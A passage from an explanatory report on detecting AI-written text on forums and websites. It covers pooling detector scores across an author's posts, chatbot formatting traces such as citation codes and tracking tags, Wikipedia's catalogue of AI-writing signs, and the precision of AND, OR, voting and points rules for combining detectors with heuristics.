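3. It converts the Binoculars ratio to a number from 0 to 100.
4. It keeps the result for seven days and shows it on every post by that author.

The target of 900 characters is about 160 words, or a little over 200 tokens, which is a reasonable amount of text for Binoculars to score. An author with 280 characters has only about 50 words, which makes the score much less reliable, but readers see the same kind of label in both cases.

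Joining posts may also cause errors. A language model can't predict a jump from a football match to a recipe, so it is likely to assign a low probability to the opening words of each new post. Binoculars corrects for some of this, as it does for unusual subject matter. But Goyal and colleagues didn't test the accuracy of the pooled scores, so the size of the problem is unknown.

They also warn that the score isn't a probability. One version of the tool showed a plain AI marker whenever the score exceeded 25, a threshold set low so that participants would see some markers during a short session. The tool didn't filter or rank posts by the score, but one of the ten participants in the second study chose "rarely show" for posts with the marker, and another wanted a way to contest labels that might be wrong.

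Pooling scores is an alternative to pooling text. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), a system for finding social media accounts run by language models, scores every tweet separately with Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR, an older detector. For each account it then calculates the mean score, the standard deviation, the highest and lowest scores, and the share of tweets above a threshold. It feeds these numbers into a larger model along with other information about the account. Each tweet's score is very noisy, but the mean over many tweets is less noisy, and the other figures preserve some information about how much the tweets differ. The highest score can be misleading, because an account with a thousand tweets will have a few extreme scores by chance.

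Some evidence suggests that detection works better on several posts by the same author than on single posts. *Who Said That?* (2023) used AI-generated answers posted on Quora and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and found that detection improved significantly when the detector had several answers from the same user. Those answers came from 2023 models, so the gain may be a different size today. La Cava and colleagues found that machine text on Reddit was often concentrated among a small fraction of users, and pooling suits such accounts well.

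### Judging a website from many pages

DeGenTWeb, a system by He and Govindan, pools scores from pages that are each long enough to score. After filtering, it runs Binoculars on 15 pages from a site and calculates nine percentiles of their scores, from the 10th to the 90th. A linear support vector machine multiplies each percentile by a learned weight and uses the sum to classify the site as mostly machine-written or not. The system does not label sites with fewer than 15 suitable pages.

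To train and test the classifier, He and Govindan used 10,000 sites archived in 2014 as human examples. For the machine examples, they had eight language models replace the main text on the pages of 1,172 of those sites, leaving the menus, layout and footers unchanged. With one page per site, the system mislabelled 0.70% of human sites and missed 15.2% of machine ones. With 15 pages, those rates fell to the 0.12% and 1.5% mentioned earlier. Most of the gain came from the first five pages, so a forum might not need 15 posts per author.

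The classifier also needed few machine-written examples. It missed 1.9% of machine-written sites with only 10 in its training data, compared with 1.5% with 400. This is probably because it has only ten adjustable parameters. A small platform could generate 10 such sites itself, though it would still need a lot of human text to measure a low false-positive rate.

Pooling only removes errors that differ from page to page. One of the human sites that DeGenTWeb wrongly flagged hosts the Bible, which language models have largely memorised, so every page looks machine-written and adding pages makes the wrong verdict more certain. Pooling also can't help when the detector mistakes a new model's writing for human text. In September 2026, He and Govindan generated 67 sites with the latest version of the website builder Wix, and DeGenTWeb missed all of them. The median page scored 0.97 on Binoculars,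 close to human text, compared with 0.86 for sites from the 2025 version. DeGenTWeb also missed every test site written by GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. When He and Govindan replaced Binoculars with Pangram's commercial detector, the system identified all the new Wix sites, which suggests that an operator with this problem needs a better detector rather than more text.

### When human and AI text are mixed

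Pooling assumes that the same source wrote everything in the pool. Suppose an author has three posts of equal length totaling 160 words, the numbers from the first example apply, and the threshold flags 1% of human authors. The detector flags the author 93% of the time if a chatbot wrote all three posts, 58% if it wrote two, and only 14% if it wrote one. When the detector flags an author with both human and AI posts, a system like *Pilot* labels the human posts as well.

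If a platform tries to catch mixed authors by flagging anyone with at least one flagged post, false positives accumulate. With a 1% false-positive rate and 15 independent posts per author, 14% of fully human authors would have at least one false flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found higher false-positive rates per applicant than per essay in pre-ChatGPT applications, because each applicant had submitted several essays. Errors on posts by the same author aren't independent, so 14% is probably too high, but people whose style resembles a chatbot's would be flagged repeatedly.

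Websites that switch to AI partway through their history cause similar trouble, because DeGenTWeb can miss them if enough of the 15 sampled pages are old. He and Govindan looked at 34,172 sites with at least four pages from before ChatGPT's launch and four from after. On 4,774 of them (14%), the 75th percentile score of the later pages was below the 25th percentile of the earlier ones, indicating a large shift towards machine writing. When they shuffled the page dates at random, only 334 sites on average met that test. One site about employee benefits kept the same author name and topics throughout, but its later posts were shorter and more formulaic.

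Pooling can also label a site as machine-written when it contains years of human work. Of the sites labelled this way in Bing search results, 883 had at least three archived pages from both the earlier and later periods. At a threshold of 0.902, Binoculars flagged 65.3% of the later pages and 5.4% of the earlier ones. A search engine that demoted a whole site would also demote its older pages.

One remedy is to pool posts by date, for example by comparing an author's last ten posts with ten from several years ago. This requires enough text from both periods, and it only works if the author's habits changed between them. If someone writes their own jokes but uses a chatbot for longer arguments, their posts will still look mixed in every period, and a moderator will have to judge the longer ones individually.

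## Formatting artefacts and other traces specific to a platform

A formatting artefact, such as a citation code that ChatGPT leaves in copied text, can reveal machine writing in a post too short for a detector to score. A platform can find most artefacts with a text search, which needs very little computation. Some artefacts are much stronger evidence than others, and the strongest are usually rare.

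A trace's precision, the share of posts containing it that are AI-generated, depends partly on how often it appears in human posts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of a forum's posts are AI-generated, and that a citation code appears in 2% of those and in one human post in 100,000. Then 99% of the posts containing the code are AI-generated. If em dashes appear in 60% of AI posts and 20% of human ones, only 14% of the posts with an em dash are AI-generated. The code is therefore much stronger evidence than the em dash that a post is AI-generated, but checking for the code alone would miss 98% of AI posts.

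### Citation codes, link tags and leftover replies

Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* is the fullest public catalogue of these traces. Volunteers from WikiProject AI Cleanup compile it from edits to the encyclopedia. It is advice, not Wikipedia policy, and the volunteers caution that some signs may not apply on other sites.

The strongest signs come from software faults. ChatGPT tracks its sources with internal codes that it should convert into ordinary citations. When the conversion fails, the copied text contains raw codes such as "oaicite" or "turn0search0". The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors* dates the second code to February 2025. Nobody types these strings by accident, but someone may quote them when discussing AI detection, so a rule should skip quotations and code blocks. The codes also don't show how much of the post the chatbot wrote, so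 a moderator on a site that allows light AI editing would still have to ask the poster.

ChatGPT may also add a tracking tag, such as `utm_source=openai`, to the links it provides. Copilot and Grok add their own tags, while Gemini and Claude do so less often. A tag almost certainly means that a chatbot supplied the link, but a person may have written all the text around it. Some Wikipedia editors, for example, use chatbots only to find citations for existing text. This sign is unavailable on sites that strip tracking tags from links.

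Sometimes people paste the chatbot's side of the conversation along with the text they asked for. In June 2026 someone tried to save a Wikipedia edit with a summary that began "Claude responded:" and then praised a sentence in the draft. Chatbots also leave blanks that users forget to fill, such as a placeholder for their name or a date like "2025-XX-XX". But similar text can come from a site's own templates, such as the note "Add spouse if reliably sourced" in many Wikipedia biographies of soldiers. The volunteers' list of suspicious phrases also includes "I hope this helps" and "let me know", which look odd in an encyclopedia article but are common on advice forums.

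Markdown is a formatting code in which double asterisks make text bold and a hash sign marks a heading. Chatbots use it heavily. Wikipedia uses a different code, so double asterisks around a phrase there suggest that someone pasted the text from a chatbot. In October 2026, Wikipedia volunteers listed Markdown among the most common signs in new AI text. The clearest case is an entire article inside a Markdown code block labelled "wikitext". On Reddit or GitHub, the asterisks are not evidence of AI use, because Markdown is the normal way to format a post. People who use those sites may also type it elsewhere out of habit.

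Invented references are harder to judge. A program can check a book's 13-digit ISBN by multiplying the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and testing whether the results add up to a multiple of 10. But a made-up number passes about one time in ten, and a real one with a typing mistake usually fails. Human editors can also produce references that look exactly like a chatbot's inventions. From 2018 to 2023, a confusing feature of Wikipedia's visual editor led many people to cite random medical papers, such as an article about rat livers in a list of Disney television films.

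Stray page code can mislead in the same way. Text pasted from Gemini sometimes arrives on Wikipedia with highlighting tags around it, apparently left over from a feature that double-checks answers. Misplaced `span` tags look just as suspicious but more often come from faulty browser extensions or a bug in Wikipedia's translation tool. An operator has to know the site's own software before attributing such faults to a chatbot.

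### Why Wikipedia deletes pages only for the clearest signs

Wikipedia's speedy-deletion policy lets administrators remove certain pages without the usual discussion. Under criterion G15, they can delete "unambiguously LLM-generated pages", but only on the basis of the most objective signs. The other signs in Wikipedia's guide aren't enough by themselves, and neither is a high detector score. In an earlier version of Wikipedia's signs of AI writing, the criterion was called "LLM-generated pages without human review", whereas the newer title emphasizes how clear the evidence is.

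Speedy deletion leaves little chance to correct a mistake, so it needs evidence that a second person can verify. Anyone who searches a page for "oaicite" will get the same result, but readers may disagree about whether the page sounds promotional. Language models learned that tone from human writers, many of whom use it.

People who judge text by its style also make too many false accusations. The volunteers cite research in which experienced annotators recognised 90% of AI texts and mistook 3.3% of human texts for AI. If 5% of new pages were AI-generated, about 41% of those annotators' accusations would be wrong. Participants who rarely used language models did only slightly better than chance. The volunteers warn that false accusations can drive away new editors.

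### Punctuation, emoji and layout

Style marks are habits that are more common in chatbot text than in most people's writing. The examples listed by the Wikipedia volunteers are title-case headings, too much bold type, emoji in front of headings or list items, and lists in which each item opens with a bold label and a colon. Models learned to use bold type this way from human writing such as sales pitches, slide decks and how-to pages, so a forum where people post that kind of text will have the same marks without any AI.

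ChatGPT and DeepSeek typically write curly quotation marks, while Gemini and Claude typically write straight ones. Microsoft Word can turn straight quotation marks into curly ones as people type, and Apple's computers and phones do so by default in most applications. A rule against curly quotation marks would therefore flag text from many iPhone users and miss most text from Claude.

A classifier can get much more out of such marks by combining them. *SurfacePrint* (Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) measures 97 features of a text's surface and ignores its words. The features cover punctuation, Markdown, mathematical notation, code and whitespace, and include the share of apostrophes that are curly and the share of list items that start with an asterisk. The paper uses these features to train a random forest, which averages the predictions of 300 decision trees.

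The human texts were answers and stories from two Stack Exchange and two Reddit collections. Seventeen language models, released between December 2022 and May 2026, responded to the same kinds of prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on 8,000 human posts and 470 texts from each model, then tested it on other texts from the same sources.

| Detector | Average AUROC, 17 models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-5.4 mini |
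|---|---|---|---|
| SurfacePrint | 0.983 | 0.937 | 0.997 |
| SurfacePrint, whitespace removed | 0.889 | 0.727 | 0.973 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.950 | 0.953 | 0.894 |

The surface features worked better on newer models, while Fast-DetectGPT worked worse. One likely reason is the training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. Zhang and colleagues compared five models before and after this training, and the average AUROC, with whitespace removed, rose from 0.771 to 0.917. The surface-feature classifier takes microseconds per text and doesn't need a language model, so even a small forum could run it on every post.

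A forum will probably get worse results than these. The classifier relies partly on blank lines and other spacing, which many sites alter when they save a post. The human texts came from existing datasets and the machine texts came straight from the models, so differences in how the texts were stored may also have improved its results. Zhang and colleagues report only AUROC, not the share of AI text caught at a low false-positive rate. They also point out that anyone can defeat the classifier by standardising the punctuation, spacing and Markdown, and that it should never be the only evidence in a high-stakes decision.

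### The order of a post's sections

An article's organisation takes much more work to change than its punctuation. In *SlopShape*, Madler (2026) tested whether AI text can be detected from its organisation alone. He collected 2,250 blog posts that 268 companies had published before ChatGPT's release. A language model turned each post into a brief, and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each wrote a new post from every brief, producing 11,250 AI posts.

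Another model then answered multiple-choice questions about every post, such as whether it states its thesis before the first section. The human posts were plain text and most AI posts contained Markdown, so Madler removed 11 questions whose answers changed when he changed only the formatting. This left 176 questions about structure and 27 about style. He trained a classifier on the answers and tested it on companies that were not in the training data.

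The structural answers alone scored 97.0 out of 100 on macro-F1, compared with 88.1 for the style answers. A typical AI post announced its thesis and plan, presented its subject as the modern replacement for an old way of working, explained it in a confident corporate voice and restated the thesis at the end. Human and AI posts differed most in this restatement. When each model reworded its own posts, the structural score fell only to 96.1.

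Despite its score, the structural classifier has a false-positive rate that would be too high for moderation. It wrongly flagged 20 of the 290 human posts (6.9%) and missed nine of the 1,450 AI posts. If 5% of posts were AI-generated, more than half its flags would be wrong. It was also less accurate on unedited text than two detectors that Madler trained on wording and surface style, both of which scored 100.

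The method also takes more computation than a text search, because a language model has to read each post 11 times, once for each group of questions. It needs articles with sections to compare. Madler's human posts had at least 600 words, and a ninety-word forum post has little structure. Madler works for Sitefire, a company whose staff also did the human checks on the model's answers, though he has released the code and prompts. The results would be most useful to a site that receives long marketing articles.

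### When style marks agree with a detector

An operator might try to confirm that a style mark indicates AI text by checking whether posts that contain it also get high detector scores. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, the November 2026 study of LinkedIn, reports this comparison for four marks: em dashes, emoji at the start of lines, the "not just X, but Y" construction, and a list of words that language models overuse, such as "delve" and "tapestry". The study uses regression to estimate how much the use of each mark changes as the score from the open *EditLens* model rises from 0 to 1, among posts of the same length.

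Across 872,469 posts, only two of the four style marks rose clearly with the score (coefficients of 0.259 and 0.350). One showed no detectable relation (−0.001), and one fell slightly (−0.007). Among posts by the same author, all four rose with the score (0.009 to 0.165). A change in one person's use of these marks may therefore be more informative than a difference between people, since some people have always used emoji.

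The differences were also far too small to use for judging a single post. Almost half the posts in the within-author comparison contained an emoji. A post that scored 0.1 higher than its author's other posts had only about 0.8% more emoji and 1.6% more bulleted lines.

Even a strong correlation between a formatting mark and the detector's score wouldn't prove who wrote the posts. *EditLens* learned from examples of AI text, and if those examples contained many em dashes, the model may have learned to treat em dashes as a sign of AI. A person who likes em dashes would then get a high score and also match the rule, and a moderator would be counting the same habit twice. The detector also mistakenly put 6.56% of LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT in its most machine-like class. To find out whether a mark indicates AI writing, an operator needs posts whose authorship is known independently of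 the detector.

### The reasons Wikipedia editors give

Wikipedia editors who believe an article contains AI text can tag it with a warning banner and add a reason. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) collected all 11,882 such tags from October 2024 to September 2026, of which 6,046, about half, included a reason. It sorted the reasons into features of the text, its content, assumptions about the author, vague impressions and references to outside resources, such as the Wikipedia guide or a detector.

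In December 2025, about 80% of the reasons given referred to some feature of the text. By September 2026 fewer than 20% did, and over 80% pointed to an outside resource. Until April, nearly all of those references were to the guide. From July, most were to a noticeboard where editors coordinate the clean-up of AI text, and the link was often the entire reason. Such a link shows that the community has noticed a page but usually gives no evidence about the writing.

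A platform that learns rules from its moderators' reports should expect similar problems. Three editors placed about 70% of the Wikipedia tags, so there are far fewer independent opinions than tags. Editors also copy one another. Reasons that cited the guide had a narrower vocabulary than the rest, and the three busiest editors were the first to link to the noticeboard in their tags, with others following about two months later. Morgenstern and colleagues did not check whether the tags were correct, so a reason's popularity is not evidence that it works.

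They also surveyed high-school and undergraduate students in Vermont and received 74 responses. The students often described AI writing as neutral and unemotional, while Wikipedia editors complained of promotional and opinionated text. Some students thought errors were a sign of AI, and others thought the absence of errors was. Morgenstern and colleagues argue that people often react to writing that doesn't suit its setting, such as a chatty encyclopedia article or a formal text message. If so, a rule based on moderators' complaints may partly enforce the site's customs, and it would most harm newcomers who don't know them.

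### Edit summaries, account names and commit trailers

Some traces appear outside the text that readers see, such as in the short summaries that Wikipedia editors can add when they save a change. People tend to write something brief, such as "ce" for "copy edit". Chatbots produce long assurances that the edit improves neutrality and follows Wikipedia's guidelines, or mention what the edit left unchanged. Wikipedia's guide describes these formulas as strong evidence that the edit itself is AI-generated, because few people would use a chatbot for the summary and then do the harder writing themselves. This is plausible but not certain, since someone who dislikes writing summaries might use a chatbot only for those.

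New drafts on Wikipedia sometimes contain a submission template that a chatbot has already set to "declined". The template is meant to send the draft to reviewers, but this setting marks the draft as declined before anyone has read it, and its author then asks at the help desk why there was no feedback. A moderator can easily check the page history to see who added the template.

GitHub, a site where programmers share code, has especially clear traces because some coding agents identify themselves. Programmers save changes as commits, and a commit's message can end in trailers, which are lines in a fixed format that record details such as a co-author's name. Anthropic's Claude Code has by default added a trailer naming Claude as co-author. Other agents work through their own accounts, and GitHub labels accounts that belong to apps as bots. Researchers can count commits with these trailers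 or account names without running a detector.

Counting commit trailers will underestimate AI use, because users can turn the trailer off, delete it or paste in code from an ordinary chatbot. Maintainers may also lose it when they combine several commits and rewrite the message. Treating every bot account as a language model would produce false matches, because Dependabot, a GitHub bot that updates software packages, writes its messages from templates. A trailer shows only that an agent worked on the code, and a person may have written the discussion around it.

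Timing and account history can also help, and Stack Exchange has used posting behaviour as a signal. Some Wikipedia editors make many trivial edits to qualify for extra editing rights. Since chatbots make this easier, Wikipedia's volunteers treat rapid text changes by someone already suspected of the practice as possible AI writing. They warn that adding a lot of AI text quickly doesn't show that someone is after extra rights.

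An account's older posts can also weaken the suspicion that its owner uses AI. If someone used bold lists and formal prose before ChatGPT and still writes the same way, those habits are poor evidence of AI. A sudden change in style is more suspicious, and so is an inconsistency such as flawless grammar in articles from someone whose discussion comments are full of mistakes.

### How the marks go out of date

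The em dash was the most famous sign of AI writing. In October 2025, FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quoted the entry on it in Wikipedia's guide as current advice. A year later, the guide's volunteer editors had moved it to a list of historical signs and dated it from 2022 to September 2026. OpenAI had tried to reduce em dashes in GPT-5.1. In July 2026 research cited by the editors, ChatGPT used fewer em dashes than professional writers did, and Claude was the only model tested that used more.

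Other marks have had similar careers:

| Mark | When it was common | What replaced or weakened it |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about a "last knowledge update" | 2022–2023 | Chatbots can search the web |
| Emoji before headings and list items | Up to about 2025 | Chatbots use them less often |
| Frequent em dashes | 2022–September 2026 | Companies trained models to avoid them |
| Warnings to treat a claim as one thing "rather than" another | Since mid-2026 | Still current in October 2026 |

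A rule based on an old sign of AI writing, such as the em dash, catches less AI text as models change, but it still wrongly flags people who use em dashes. Its precision therefore falls even if the rule stays the same. People may also begin to write more like chatbots, and the volunteers cite research that found signs of this in podcasts as early as 2024. Publishing a list of signs can make precision fall faster by showing people what to remove. The volunteers ask editors not to just remove the signs, since this hides the evidence and leaves problems such as false claims in place.

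Old rules are still useful for searching old posts if the rules are dated. The "rather than" warnings were very rare in AI text before mid-2026, so they are poor evidence that a post from 2024 is AI-generated. Zhang and colleagues found the same limit in their surface features. A version trained on Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, had an AUROC of 0.969 on that model's 2026 successor but only 0.301, worse than guessing, on a small model from 2022. Researchers tracking AI text over several years therefore need rules or training examples from each period. Otherwise, they could mistake a change in formatting for a change in the amount of AI writing.

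When a sign becomes outdated also depends on the kind of text. Wikipedia's volunteers now class closing summaries as historical, but restating the thesis at the end was the strongest sign in Madler's blog posts, which recent models wrote. A blog that ignored every sign Wikipedia lists as outdated would have lost one of its best.

### Example rules for a forum

Imagine a home-repair forum that formats posts with its own codes instead of Markdown and keeps the original text of every post. Many members write on phones. The forum's rules limit AI-written answers but allow people to use chatbots for research. Its operator could start with these rules:

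| Rule | What a match justifies | Check before use |
|---|---|---|
| The post contains "oaicite" or a code like "turn0search0", outside quotations and code blocks | Flag the post, then let a moderator confirm | Search old posts for the same strings, and read any recent matches in threads about AI |
| A link has a chatbot's tracking tag | Record that a chatbot found the link, without flagging the text | Confirm that the site keeps tags, and read a sample of matches to see how many have human text |
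| The post contains a reply to the user, such as "Here is a revised version of your post" | Send to a moderator | Search old posts for each phrase, and drop any that members use with one another |
| The post has Markdown headings or bold markers that the site doesn't support | Count as supporting evidence | Measure how often old posts contain them, especially those by programmers |
| The post has several emoji-led lines or bold labels, and the author's older posts have none | Count as weak supporting evidence | Compare phone and computer users, and exclude text from the site's own templates |
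| The post has em dashes or curly quotation marks | Nothing | None, because the rule stays off |

Before searching posts for traces such as raw Markdown or tracking tags, the operator should paste some chatbot answers into the forum's editor, from a phone and from a computer, and look at what the site stores. If the editor converts the Markdown or deletes the tags, a rule that searches for them can't work.

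Old posts can show how often people produce a mark by themselves, but the operator needs many of them. If a search finds no matches in n human posts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Finding none in 30,000 posts therefore suggests a rate below one in 10,000. That would be low enough for the citation codes if 5% of posts are AI-generated and 2% of those contain the codes, since at least 91% of matches would then be AI-generated. Old posts don't include newer human uses, such as members quoting the codes to complain about them, so someone should also read a sample of recent matches.

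Each rule also needs to be reviewed every few months and whenever a popular chatbot changes. The operator can generate new answers to typical repair questions, paste them into the forum's editor and count how many still contain each mark. If a mark has disappeared, the operator should stop applying its rule to new posts and use it only to search posts from the period when it worked.

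## Rules for combining the detector with the heuristics

A detector and a heuristic will often give conflicting results for a post. The detector may give a low score to a post full of raw Markdown, or a high score to one with no suspicious formatting. A combination rule turns these results into one verdict. In the worked example below, flags from the same detector and heuristic are correct 59% of the time under one rule and 97% under another.

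### Length gates

A gate is a condition, usually a minimum length, that a post must meet before the detector scores it. A minimum length prevents all detector flags on shorter posts, both correct and false.

A gate raises precision only if the detector does worse on the posts that the gate removes. Suppose a detector catches 72% of AI posts and flags 4.5% of human posts at every length, and 60% of each kind are long enough to pass the gate. The system then catches 43% of all AI posts and flags 2.7% of all human posts. Both rates fall by the same proportion, so precision doesn't change.

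Detectors often do much worse on short posts. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) reports that Binoculars, with a threshold set on 200-token texts, wrongly flagged 29% of human texts that were 10 tokens long. Setting a separate threshold for each length kept the average rate at 5.0%. But none of the three zero-shot detectors in the study caught 80% of machine text at any length from 10 to 200 tokens. A forum that replaced its gate with separate thresholds would therefore wrongly flag fewer people but still miss many short AI posts.

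The gate should apply only to the detector, so the program should search for traces such as citation codes before checking the length.

### Requiring both signals or either one

An AND rule flags a post only if the detector and the heuristic both do. An OR rule flags it if either does. If a and b are the two false-positive rates and the errors are independent, the combined rates are:

AND: a × b

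OR: a + b − (a × b)

The same formulas give the combined sensitivities. For example, suppose 1,000 of 10,000 posts are AI-generated. The detector has a sensitivity of 0.72 and a false-positive rate of 0.045, the figures Visokay and colleagues measured for open Pangram on RAID and on old English-only web pages. The heuristic, which is invented, matches 40% of AI posts and 2% of human ones.

| Rule | AI posts caught | Human posts flagged | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision |
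|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 720 | 405 | 72% | 4.5% | 64% |
| Heuristic alone | 400 | 180 | 40% | 2.0% | 69% |
| AND | 288 | 8 | 29% | 0.09% | 97% |
| OR | 832 | 577 | 83% | 6.4% | 59% |

The AND rule suits a forum that removes posts automatically, if the forum can accept missing 71% of the AI posts. The rule can also save a lot of computing. A text search takes almost no computing, so the program can run the heuristic first and send only the 580 matching posts to the detector.

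The OR rule has lower precision than either signal alone. The heuristic adds 112 AI posts that the detector missed but also 172 human posts, so only 39% of the extra flags are correct. That is far below the heuristic's overall precision of 69%, because the detector already catches most of the AI posts that the heuristic matches. An operator deciding whether to add a rule with OR should therefore look at the posts that only the new rule flags.

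A rare trace that is nearly certain to indicate AI text passes this test easily. With the invented rates from the earlier citation-code example (2% of AI posts and one in 100,000 human posts), an OR rule would flag about six more AI posts and almost no more human ones.

A single bad component can make an OR rule much less accurate. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested ways of combining detectors for AI-generated images. One rule took the highest score from any detector, which works much like OR. It was 71.9% accurate, 22.9 percentage points below a trained combination, because one detector wrongly flagged 396 real images. A forum with ten text rules can likewise flag human posts wrongly if one of the rules matches a common human habit.

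### When the errors overlap

The 97% precision of the AND rule depends on independence. Among human posts, a false flag from the detector must not make a false match from the heuristic any more likely. This can easily fail, for example if people who write in a formal, orderly way also like bulleted lists. With a correlation of r between the two kinds of false flag, the AND rule's false-positive rate becomes:

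a × b + r × √[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

If the correlation is 0.2, the first term is still 0.09%, but the second adds 0.58%, so the rate rises to 0.67%. The rule now wrongly flags about 60 human posts instead of 8, and its precision falls from 97% to 83%. In the worst case, the detector also flags every human post that the heuristic wrongly matches. The rule then makes 180 false flags and its precision is 62%, slightly below that of the detector alone, so the forum would lose most of its correct flags without gaining precision.

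The OR rule is slightly more precise when the two signals' false flags overlap, because a post that both wrongly flag counts only once. At a correlation of 0.2, the rule's false flags fall from 577 to 525.

Two detectors can have nearly independent false flags if they work differently. Visokay and colleagues ran open Pangram, a trained classifier, and Binoculars, which measures predictability, on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022 and treated every flag as false. They found that 5,278 pages were flagged by both detectors, close to the 5,422 expected if the flags were independent. A rule requiring both detectors to agree would have flagged about 0.3% of the pages, while open Pangram alone flagged at least 9% in every group of sites they compared.

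Despite that average, there could still be some overlap between the two detectors' mistakes. Open Pangram had more false flags than Binoculars on .com sites but fewer on government and university sites. Such differences lower the overall correlation, even if the detectors tend to make the same mistakes within each type of site.

The same two detectors were less independent on AI text. Their misses on RAID had a correlation of 0.27, and differences in text length explained almost none of it. This implies that about 13% of the texts got past both detectors, compared with 8% if their misses had been independent. In the worked example, a correlation of 0.27 among AI posts would lower the OR rule's sensitivity from 83% to 77% and raise the AND rule's from 29% to 35%.

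Detectors from the same developer can be much more likely to miss the same texts. The misses of open Pangram and the commercial Pangram 4 were correlated at 0.43 on RAID and 0.56 on texts that people had written with a language model. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the RAID texts that the open model missed, but 4% of those that the open model caught. Visokay and colleagues suggest that the two detectors may share training data or methods. They left Pangram 4 out of their statistical model because treating it as independent would have counted the same evidence twice.

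A style heuristic may have a similar problem, since it examines the same words and punctuation as the detector. *SV-Detect* (2026) describes a detector that uses a language model's internal activity, and compares it with a simple model that only counts features such as em dashes, curly quotes, Markdown and words like "moreover". The simple model had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 on one benchmark and 0.88 to 0.91 on another. The features it weighted most overlapped substantially with the words that best represented the main detector's internal signal. Someone who naturally writes with those features could therefore trigger both the heuristic and the detector.

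Metadata traces, such as posting speed or an account name, come from outside the text. A person's formal style shouldn't affect how quickly they post, so these traces probably share fewer errors with a detector. But a speed rule and a detector may both wrongly flag a shop that publishes twenty template-based notices in a minute.

An operator can measure the overlap by running both signals on old human posts. With the rates in the example, both signals would flag about 9 of 10,000 posts if their errors are independent and about 67 if the correlation is 0.2, so a sample of that size is enough to tell the two cases apart.

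### Majority votes

With three or more signals, a platform can flag a post when most of the signals flag it. Suppose the forum adds a second hypothetical heuristic that matches 30% of AI posts and 3% of human ones, again with independent errors. A two-of-three vote would catch 45% of AI posts and flag 0.28% of human ones, for a precision of 95%. This is a reasonable compromise between the AND rule and the detector alone. But the vote gives every signal the same weight regardless of its accuracy, so two weak heuristics can outvote a good detector.

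In *Echoes of Automation*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted a news article as AI-generated if at least two of three detectors (Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and GPTZero) flagged it. They applied this rule to over 40,000 articles published between 2020 and 2024, excluding those under 150 words. They chose these three detectors after testing several on about 17,000 *Washington Post* articles from 2012 to 2017. Binoculars wrongly flagged 0.04% of those articles, Fast-DetectGPT 2.97% and GPTZero 0.12%.

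Ansari and colleagues gave no error rate for the vote itself, but it can't have wrongly flagged more than 0.16% of the *Post* articles. Any two of the three detectors must include Binoculars or GPTZero, which together flagged at most that share. If the detectors' errors were independent, the vote would have wrongly flagged about 0.005% of them.

The false-positive rate may be higher for other kinds of news. Some of the flagged items from radio and broadcast outlets were templates, such as weather forecasts and subscription advertisements. Templates are predictable, so several detectors can misclassify them at once, and a vote among detectors offers little protection. The study also reports that flagged articles became about ten times as common in local news after ChatGPT's release. Most flags from before the release were presumably false, so a slightly different false-positive rate could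 change that ratio a lot.

Adding more detectors doesn't eliminate shared errors. *FIBER* (2026) compares its own statistical method with a vote among 14 detectors. At least eight must flag a text, and each has one vote regardless of its accuracy. If several of the 14 measure predictability in similar ways, eight votes may amount to far fewer than eight independent pieces of evidence.

The best way to combine votes also depends on how many false flags the platform can accept. In *DWT-Fusion*, Özdaş and Osmanoğlu (2026) used wavelets, a mathematical tool that separates rapid changes from slow ones, to measure how the predictability of a text fluctuates from word to word. They produced 60 scores for each text by varying the language model, the wavelet and the way of summarising the result. They then compared hard voting, which counts verdicts, with soft voting, which averages the scores after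 putting them on a common scale. The weighted versions gave more weight to scores that did better on a separate set of texts.

The table shows their results on M4, a benchmark of about 163,000 texts from several subjects and languages.

| Method | AUROC | AI text caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted hard voting | 0.848 | 26.2% |
| Equal hard voting | 0.846 | 15.6% |
| Weighted soft voting | 0.842 | 32.5% |
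| Equal soft voting | 0.819 | 31.7% |
| Best single wavelet score | 0.819 | 31.4% |
| Likelihood-rank ratio, an older single score | 0.774 | 31.9% |

Weighted hard voting had the highest AUROC, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught less AI text than the older single score, which had the lowest AUROC in the table. One likely reason is that hard voting ignores how strong each score is, which matters most when a platform wants to flag only the clearest cases. Even the best voting method caught only 0.6 percentage points more AI text than the older score, too small a gain to justify the extra computing.

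Voting helped more on HC3, an easier benchmark of ChatGPT answers. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 94% of the AI-generated texts, compared with 91% for the best single wavelet score. On MAGE, which includes text from many language models, no method caught more than 2.3%. All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Özdaş and Osmanoğlu chose the best version of each method by its results on the test texts. A forum should choose its rule using one set of posts and run the final test on another.

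### Lowering the threshold for posts with a suspicious mark

A heuristic can change the detector score required to flag a post instead of classifying the post directly. In the worked example, 10% of all posts are AI-generated, but 69% of the posts that match the heuristic are, so it makes sense to flag matching posts at a lower detector score.

Suppose lowering the detector's threshold would raise its sensitivity from 72% to 85% and its false-positive rate from 4.5% to 10%. Lowering it for every post would add 130 correct flags and 495 false ones. Lowering it only for posts that match the heuristic would add 52 correct flags and about 10 false ones, if the errors are independent. Precision would rise from 64% to 65%, and the system would catch 77% of the AI posts. An OR rule would catch more AI posts but add many more false flags.

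People who use the suspicious mark in their own writing now have a 10% chance of being falsely flagged for each post they write, compared with 4.5% for everyone else. If the mark is common among, for example, people who write in a word processor before posting, the forum has made its system less accurate for that group. Raising the threshold for accounts that have a long record of similar writing from before ChatGPT could protect some of them.

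### Points scores

A points score gives each signal a number of points and flags posts whose total passes a threshold. Deriving the points from probability theory is better than guessing them. Each signal is worth the natural logarithm of a ratio, the share of AI posts that have the signal divided by the share of human posts that have it. In the worked example, a detector flag is worth log(0.72 ÷ 0.045), or 2.8 points, and a heuristic match is worth log(0.40 ÷ 0.02), or 3.0.

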